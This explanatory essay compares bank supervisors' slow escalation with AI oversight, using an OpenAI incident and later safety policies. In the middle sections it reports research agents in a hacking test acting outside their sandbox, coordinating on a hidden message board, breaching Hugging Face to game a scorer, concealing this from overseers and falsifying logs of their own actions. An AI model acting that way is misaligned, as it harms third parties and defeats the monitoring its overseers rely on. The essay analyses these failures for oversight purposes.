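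By 27 June the case for stopping was much stronger. The agents were now taking a hacking test with safeguards off, and responders knew that they were communicating and moving through the company's network. On 5 July responders also knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. In a July 2026 post about another persistent model, OpenAI wrote that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, "including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox". If staff had noticed this behaviour before the restart, it gave them another reason to expect a second attempt. It therefore seems fair to say that OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the June alert, and fairer still to say that it should not have restarted them in July, when they were already stopped and caution required only a longer wait.

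It is less certain that an earlier stop would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI halted its cyber tests in early July, but agents got out again within about a day of the restart. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and made the same narrow repair, much the same thing might have happened a week sooner. The halt needed to last until someone had worked out how the agents were getting out and why they kept trying.

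Acting in May would also have meant acting before OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model. According to Willison's timeline, that training began on 11 June, 16 days after agents first got online through Artifactory. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the old one was open, according to the technical report. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Closing the board before 11 June would have removed one place where the model could learn this behaviour, though perhaps not the only one, since OpenAI found agents using other improvised channels during training. As with SVB's bonds, the problem was harder to fix by the time anyone treated it as urgent.

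OpenAI makes the more specific claim that its current chain-of-thought monitors, had they been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Hindsight probably inflates this estimate too, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch the behaviour its investigation had uncovered for use in its retrospective reviews. A page might not have prevented the breach anyway, since staff had received an alert two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

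### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day as OpenAI's. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

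They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message, on the evening of 8 July. An overseer who had spotted that message would have had a little over two days to act before the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that the agents went there to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to produce the required answers within hours. The agents' reasoning showed a concern that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

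Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A shorter post by Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This somewhat supports OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read agents' reasoning. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made small falsifications in records of their own actions, so an overseer could not trust every log.

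The investigation did not cover why OpenAI missed its warnings. OpenAI limited the scope to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

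The explanation of the decisions in May, June and July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. State officials may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### New rules for escalation

OpenAI's changes to incident response correspond closely to what went wrong. The company is drawing up a list, graded by severity, of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must respond and who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

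OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts from its new monitors. The 30-minute target described earlier comes from this arrangement. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the activity to continue, whereas at SVB in 2021 the burden fell on those who wanted to act. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run if they had classed the alert as severe enough.

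The rule would also have helped on 19 July. If it had applied to the 12:03 alert and staff had responded to the page at once, they would have paused the tests by around 12:33, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule depends on someone answering the page. In August, OpenAI was still developing a system that would automatically end a test if nobody responded within a short time, along with tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

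### The model work OpenAI paused

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, and two days later it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and stopped another version from the same family that the reported shutdown had missed.

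OpenAI then took measures that extended beyond the models involved. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The incident was one reason, and another was preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the critical level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

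Restarting was slower this time. Staff reviewed each type of work separately and had to move some of it to a more secure environment before it could resume. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models.

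OpenAI imposed these pauses on itself, and bills that would let the government order a shutdown came after the incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, said there was no assurance that OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic would take that time under market pressure. On 26 August the largest run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered what it called more evidence of alignment. It had not announced how much evidence would be enough.

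## The case for automatic consequences

OpenAI did not say in advance how much evidence it would need to restart its largest training run. Supporters of automatic consequences want institutions to settle such questions early, before they have a launch to protect or a client they might offend.

Advocates of automatic consequences argue that officials deciding whether to escalate have reasons to delay. Acting causes immediate trouble, such as a halted test or a quarrel with a bank's directors, while waiting another week seems harmless and may bring better evidence. A careful official can make a series of sensible decisions to wait and still act too late, as supervisors did when they postponed Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade. If a rule sets the response in advance, the official no longer has to persuade every colleague who might object. The bank or developer also knows what response to expect,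 which gives it a reason to start fixing problems early.

In the invented case of the misconfigured agents, the committee's decision took 45 of the 100 days. If a rule had required engineers to start the repair as soon as the reviewer delivered the finding, they would have finished on day 55, before the failure on day 80. The rule would not have shortened the 20 days it took to notice the error.

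### Seventy-two troubled banks

The best-known evidence for this view comes from American banking. In April 1991 GAO reported on 72 banks that had struggled to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage. GAO judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases, because the bank had known about the underlying problems and failed to address them, or had a history of noncompliance or repeated violations.

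The three federal regulators had wide discretion, and all preferred to work informally with banks. A month earlier, GAO had testified to Congress that banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest actions available, and that banks treated more mildly did not improve.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because regulators chose which banks to treat severely. It may overstate how well strong measures work if regulators reserved them for banks whose owners could still raise money, since those banks might have recovered anyway, and it understates their effect if regulators used them only on the worst cases. The sample also included only banks that already had capital problems. It left out any bank that fixed its problems after an informal warning from an examiner, before its capital suffered, so the results cannot show how often informal supervision succeeds.

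The finding about the 37 banks is stronger because it does not depend on comparing outcomes. A bank that knows what is wrong and repeatedly fails to fix it gives its supervisor a good reason to escalate, whatever happens afterwards. GAO proposed a "tripwire" system, in which supervisors would have to act promptly and forcefully against specific unsafe practices.

### Prompt corrective action

Congress adopted part of this idea in December 1991, when it passed the law on prompt corrective action. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital and attaches consequences to the lower ones. The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets. Supervisors also apply ratios that weight assets by risk, and a bank's weakest ratio determines its category.

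| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to just under 5% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, limit its growth and seek approval for acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | The supervisor must add at least one further measure, such as ordering the bank to sell shares or replace managers |
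| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The supervisor must normally place the bank in the hands of a receiver or conservator |

The law generally gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to submit its plan and the supervisor another 60 to accept or reject it. Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who winds the bank up, or a conservator, who runs it temporarily. A supervisor who wants to wait or take another course must get the FDIC's agreement and document why that would work better.

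The first severe test of prompt corrective action was the banking crisis that began in 2008. In its 2011 evaluation, GAO found that every bank that went through the process and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. This is a poor result for a law meant to limit such losses, though the finding covers only failed banks and so leaves out any that raised capital to stay out of a lower category. Most of the regulators and others GAO consulted thought the law encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

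### Why capital falls late

Bad decisions reduce a bank's capital only once the bank records a loss. Suppose a bank with $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital starts lending carelessly. An examiner could see the careless lending in the first year, but most borrowers keep paying for two years and the ratio of capital to assets barely moves. In the third year the bank writes off $5 million of bad loans, which leaves $3 million of capital against $95 million of assets, or about 3.2%. The bank is now undercapitalised, and its 45 days begin.

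GAO had described this problem before Congress passed the law. In an April 1991 report, it called capital a lagging indicator and proposed industry-wide measures of unsafe practice to complement the capital standards. Regulators told GAO that trouble with assets, earnings or management was the main cause of capital difficulties, yet they aimed their enforcement at capital. Congress then tied the law's automatic consequences to capital, the same lagging indicator.

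GAO asked for other triggers in 2011 and again in a 2024 report, where it suggested interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management as possible triggers. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

Rapid growth shows why such a trigger could help and why it is hard to set. According to GAO, total assets grew by 198% at Silicon Valley Bank and 134% at Signature between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. A rule requiring action once assets doubled within two years would have applied to both banks by the end of 2021, before interest rates rose. But such a threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, and the median doesn't show how many sound banks would also have crossed it.

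The FDIC is moving towards a simpler trigger, the age of a finding. Officials told GAO that they intended to tighten the agency's 2023 rule by requiring examiners to escalate uncorrected findings rather than just consider doing so. This trigger does not require predicting which risk will bring down a bank. It would have suited Signature's long-standing liquidity findings, but would have helped little with interest rates at Silicon Valley Bank, where the only finding specifically about them was less than four months old.

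### Capability thresholds in AI

AI developers have a rough equivalent in capability thresholds, the "if" half of the if-then commitments in their safety frameworks. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

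A capability threshold should give earlier warning than bank capital does, because a model acquires a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm. A fair example of the rule working as intended came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards for its weapons threshold because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An official who was free to wait for proof might still not have acted by then. It is also possible that the risk was low and the safeguards were unnecessary.

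*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, though the post gives his personal views. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards), because a published commitment helped get many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Even so, this is some of the best available evidence that a fixed requirement can change what an AI company does, and it comes from someone who wanted to loosen the requirements.

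Triggers are harder to measure for AI than for banks, where supervisors can at least calculate a ratio. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because it thought they might miss new dangers or set off the safeguards too early. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was warning that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Such a threshold fixes the response in advance, but people can still lose time arguing over whether a model has crossed it.

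### Audits of what researchers understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether a developer's staff understand the work they approve, rather than measuring the model. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person who approves work without understanding it is less likely to notice a flaw or a sign of misbehaviour.

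Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. As in the oral defence of a thesis, the team as a whole would have to explain the design, how the software behaves and the decisions behind the work. It would not have to explain model behaviour that nobody in the industry could explain.

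A team could pass, pass on conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work, including releases for internal use. An executive would be responsible for the repair and have a deadline, and the pause would end only when the auditors had verified the result. If the meeting was not held in time, the work would go on hold as though the team had failed. Restrictions would stay in place while the review board considered an appeal. The company therefore could not escape the restrictions by delaying, whereas the findings at Silicon Valley Bank had no default of this kind.

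If a unit failed repeatedly, or a failure affected a critical system, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Missing a repair deadline would not by itself lead to this heavier penalty, but the original pause would remain in force.

Auditors could check only a sample. If a share *p* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is

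1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a quarter of the work is below standard, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% is below standard, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore better at revealing a general loss of understanding than at catching one dangerous experiment. When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues suggest using signs of risk to choose which cases to audit.

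The design is still a proposal, and it depends on judgement. Auditors would have to decide whether an answer shows real understanding and whether a gap is critical, and the company's own research leaders would enforce the pause. One advantage is that the audits test something people can check today. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher doubted that anyone could draw a useful line for runaway AI research, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Comprehension may have the same weakness, since a team could fully understand a dangerous project.

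### Anthropic gives up its general commitment to pause

A heavy automatic consequence can also corrupt the assessment meant to trigger it. Karnofsky makes this objection from experience. Under the old policy, as people understood it, the highest thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models against government-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it with much the same effect.

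Karnofsky also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the public might not be alarmed, because a company may be unable for a long time to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Declaring that a model had crossed a line would therefore have done the company great damage for little visible benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic's decisions were actually unreasonable.

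Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to delay. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and it has yet to match them. Anthropic can still pause at other times.

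Critics replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast. The commenter argued that if the company can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders no longer want to pause, it has not committed to anything. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that the idea had always included escape clauses in case competitors rushed ahead, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

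The critics have the stronger argument about the promise. A rule meant to restrain people who are tempted to wait does little if the company can suspend it when it becomes expensive. But Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments still holds, and it applies outside AI. A bank close to a capital threshold has a reason to put off recording its losses. Banking law keeps the threshold and gives outside examiners access to the books, so that the bank is not the only judge of its own condition. Karnofsky's objection is therefore strongest against triggers that a company assesses for itself, although outsiders can also hesitate when they know that their finding will shut something down.

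### Anthropic meets its threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, which concerns automated AI research. There are two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

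Doubling the rate means making two years' progress, at the previous rate, in one year. If a measure of capability had been multiplying by 9 each year, it would multiply by 81 at the doubled rate. The comparison uses both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic made the announcement on 10 November 2026 in an amended filing for its stock-market launch. The company said it based the decision on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, not on the performance of its current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating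 AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The word "expect" addresses the weakness GAO found in bank capital. Anthropic conceded in its filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. By the time a test shows faster progress, the research that produced it is over. In the first version of the filing, in October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a November revision, it added that this had happened before. A trigger that accepts forecasts can go off sooner, but it gives outsiders less to check. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

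Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's own plan at this level consists of:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- comprehensive records of critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- systematic checks of how its models behave, including attempts to defeat its own auditing methods;
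- internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws;
- published risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The timing of the outside review is less clear. The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Because the threshold was met by expectation, there may not yet be a model that triggers the review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, so the next report after August's was due by February 2027.

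Karnofsky's supporters could take the announcement as confirmation, since Anthropic found it easier to admit crossing a line once the admission no longer obliged it to pause. Critics could reply that the warning came only after Anthropic had removed the pause it was meant to trigger. Both readings fit the facts. Anthropic may also have had a more ordinary reason for the announcement, since a company selling shares can face legal claims if it leaves out something important to investors.

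On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident or concern had prompted it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic's leaders chose to delay training, and no published threshold required them to do so.

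Anthropic has also adopted one small rule that takes effect automatically. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is clear when the period starts, and nobody has to find a danger first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the period hopelessly short. Even over six further generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

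In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the delay, Amodei (2026) still described pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the old commitment but would also bind competitors. He also wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which would partly address the concern that companies judge themselves. Legislators would still have to define the thresholds. Anthropic reworded its own threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

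## The case for supervisors' judgement

Anthropic reworded one threshold twice in 2026, although it was writing only for itself. People who trust supervisors' judgement more than fixed triggers would have expected that. A trigger has to rest on something officials can define and measure in advance, and institutions often fail for other reasons. Congress based its trigger for banks on capital, and by that measure Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature looked sound until shortly before they failed.

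Requirements also tend to accumulate. If examiners write up every procedural lapse, a bank ends up with a long list, and its managers may start with whatever is easiest to close. Only one of SVB's 31 open findings dealt specifically with interest rates. An examiner who was free to drop minor findings could have told the directors plainly that rising rates might ruin the bank.

A bad rule is also hard to withdraw. A supervisor who has misjudged a risk can change course the next day, whereas a legislature may need years to replace a threshold that made sense when it passed. Supervisors who rely on judgement need not be lenient. In the earlier example of careless lending, an examiner with broad powers could have stepped in during the first year, long before the capital ratio fell.

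### The Federal Reserve's new principles

American bank regulators have adopted much of this argument since 2025, especially the part about minor findings. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's supervision division told its staff to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published these principles in November, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen supervisors' focus, not to narrow it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced them with a longer version in April.

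Under the April version, examiners may issue a finding about a bank's safety only if the problem, left uncorrected, would create a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already done significant harm. Enforcement for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. The vice chair can grant exceptions. Examiners can still mention lesser problems as nonbinding observations. They will normally do the same with a serious problem if the bank found it first and promptly began a reasonable repair.

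The principles also change how examiners close findings. If a bank's internal auditors are effective and have confirmed a repair, examiners should assess the auditors' work instead of repeating it. Examiners should close the finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts. If it does not, they can issue a new finding or take stronger action. This shortens verification, but a repair can look complete and still fail, as OpenAI found after it rebuilt Artifactory.

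### The rule for other banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC have put similar standards into a binding regulation, which they proposed in October 2025 and finalised on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Guidance is easier to revise than a regulation, and the Federal Reserve replaced its first principles within six months.

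| | Needed for a finding | Needed for enforcement against an unsafe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve guidance | Significant probability of significant financial harm | Abnormal probability of abnormal financial harm |
| OCC and FDIC rule | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions, or a breach of banking law | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm |

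The rule also covers harm that has already happened and a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to banks, explains that "likely" means more than merely possible.

Several people who commented on the proposal suggested defining "likely" as a chance of at least 51%, or setting a minimum loss that would count as material. The two agencies refused in the Federal Register (2026), arguing that a requirement to quantify would rest on subjective assumptions and give "a false sense of precision". They also declined to set a period within which the harm must be likely. Examiners must instead use objective facts and sound reasoning, and tell the bank the basis for their conclusion.

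The rule relies on examiners' judgement but also restricts it. An examiner who believes that weak procedures will lead to trouble, but cannot yet connect them to financial harm or a breach of the law, may offer only an observation. One supporter welcomed the proposal partly because it limited examiners' discretion. According to the rule's explanation, failing to correct a finding is not in itself an unsafe practice. This fits awkwardly with the FDIC's plan to make examiners escalate old findings, because a finding's age alone would not justify an order for unsafe practice.

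Some opponents objected that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that the standard neglects unlikely but severe dangers. The provision on the insurance fund partly addresses these objections, because the agencies accept that a financially healthy bank could still endanger the fund in a crisis if it has no workable plan for raising emergency cash. Examiners had criticised the emergency funding plans at both SVB and Signature.

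### Would the new standards have helped with SVB?

The OCC and FDIC believe their standard for findings could have dealt with the risks that brought down SVB. They argue that throughout 2022, examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding to a bank vulnerable to one.

Examiners could easily have met the Federal Reserve's new standard by September 2022. Under the April principles, an estimated loss clearly counts as significant harm if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised with its assets at fair value, and SVB's unrealised losses already exceeded its capital. In late 2021, when a remedy would have been cheaper, the losses were far smaller, and examiners would have needed to forecast higher interest rates. The principles allow such a forecast if there is enough evidence to make it plausible.

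But SVB's examiners could have issued an earlier finding on interest rates under the old standards too, and they did not. The April principles might also have hindered the 2022 downgrade, when SVB's overall grade fell together with its management grade. Examiners can no longer give management more weight than the other grades, so they would probably have found it harder to justify that downgrade and the enforcement that normally follows.

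### A new review of the 2023 failures

Supporters of the changes have a new account of why supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier internal review as rushed and limited in scope, and names Starling, an outside firm, to lead a new one. In initial findings that Bowman announced in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Bowman later told Congress that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), which summarises the testimony, says Starling blamed the division of authority between the Board in Washington and the regional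 Reserve Banks in its second report.

The first of these reports deserves some caution. Campbell (2026) pointed out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that it mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews. In a June letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence because the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, whose policies are part of the dispute.

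Even if Starling is right, its conclusions support only some of the new measures. If supervisors already knew about the danger in March 2022, then many minor findings had not hidden it from them. They needed somebody with clear authority to act, and Bowman says the Federal Reserve is reorganising its leadership for that purpose. A higher standard for findings helps overly cautious supervisors less, because it gives them more to prove.

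### Barr's dissent

Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's original review and therefore has a stake in this argument, opposes most of the changes. In his November 2025 speech *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), he argued that weak management usually shows in confused responsibilities and in warnings that do not reach the right people before it shows in a shortage of capital or cash. A test based on financial harm will detect those early problems late.

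In reply to similar comments, the OCC and FDIC said that nobody had demonstrated a link between a bank's procedures and later financial trouble. But Barr cites a 2021 working paper from the OCC itself, in which Lewis Gaul and Jonathan Jones found that management grades helped predict banks' later risk and performance. The paper weakens the agencies' answer but doesn't prove the critics right, because a management grade covers more than procedures.

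Barr also objected to a separate change to the ratings of large bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve completed that month. The change removed the presumption that a large firm with significant deficiencies would face enforcement, so supervisors now have to justify acting against such a firm rather than leaving it alone.

Barr's most practical objection is about staff. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision division in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026, and other regulators were shrinking too. Judgement depends on people with enough experience and time to exercise it, and staff shortages had already slowed the FDIC's work on Signature.

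### "Trust but verify" in California

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank examiner, who can inspect the books and impose escalating penalties. Arguing for judgement in AI oversight therefore largely means arguing for trusting the companies' own judgement and checking it afterwards.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, takes this approach. Developers design their own safeguards and must disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies can check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, gives two reasons for this approach. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, and their disclosures should give legislators better evidence for later rules, which would ease the evidence dilemma. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

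This is a sensible way to avoid writing a poor safeguard into law. But the state has to be able to verify what it is told, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see a new challenge in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. If that happens, a state that waits for evidence before writing its next rule may be collecting evidence about models that developers have already replaced.

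The pool of experts is small, too. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. Moves like these spread knowledge between companies and government, but people may then have to check the work of former colleagues or possible future employers.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order and an accord with six of them: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes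 the accord as a voluntary framework of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies arrange these reviews themselves.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
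|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These are calendar dates, so nobody can argue about the start event, as they could about when OpenAI "discovered" its agents' behaviour. The periods are also short, with 28 days to hire an auditor and 59 to adopt standards, although the companies had already taken 65 days after the accord to agree on the dates.

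However, the deadlines only cover setting up oversight. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments sets one for responding to their findings. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report the following autumn and spend another year fixing the problems without missing any of these deadlines. The internal standards and the board meeting are also due by the same date, so a committee that meets on time may have very little compliance to review.

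The default when a deadline expires is weaker still. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a date breaks no law and can keep training and releasing models. Publicity may be enough to make the companies hire auditors, because everyone will know in January whether they have. It will do less to speed up a company's response to a finding that only the company and its auditor have seen.

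### When discretion becomes delay

The most serious problem with relying on judgement is that the people who would rather wait are usually the ones a supervisor deals with every day. This slowed the regulators in GAO's 1991 study and the supervisors who postponed SVB's downgrade. An auditor whom an AI company has hired, and can replace, is less independent than either group.

Political pressure can have the same effect. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, senators asked about reports that Bowman may have pressured examiners, or removed them from their roles, after bank executives complained. Those reports are allegations, but the April principles openly encourage banks to report supervisors who depart from them. This gives banks some protection from overzealous examiners, but it also gives examiners a reason not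 to pursue borderline cases.

Supporters of judgement can reply that discretion does not have to be informal. An official who decides to wait could be required to write down why, sign the decision and set a date to review it. The banking rule already requires reasons from examiners who act, but not from those who leave a problem alone, and the bank is unlikely to ask them for any. Prompt corrective action is a better model, since it requires a supervisor who wants to wait to give written reasons.

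At SVB, such a record would have named the official who postponed the downgrade in 2021. It could also have reopened the question as soon as interest rates began to rise, instead of leaving it for six months. At OpenAI, the staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June could have been required to review that advice within two days. The review would have taken place five days before Artifactory broke down, and might have alerted managers who did not know the agents' message board existed.

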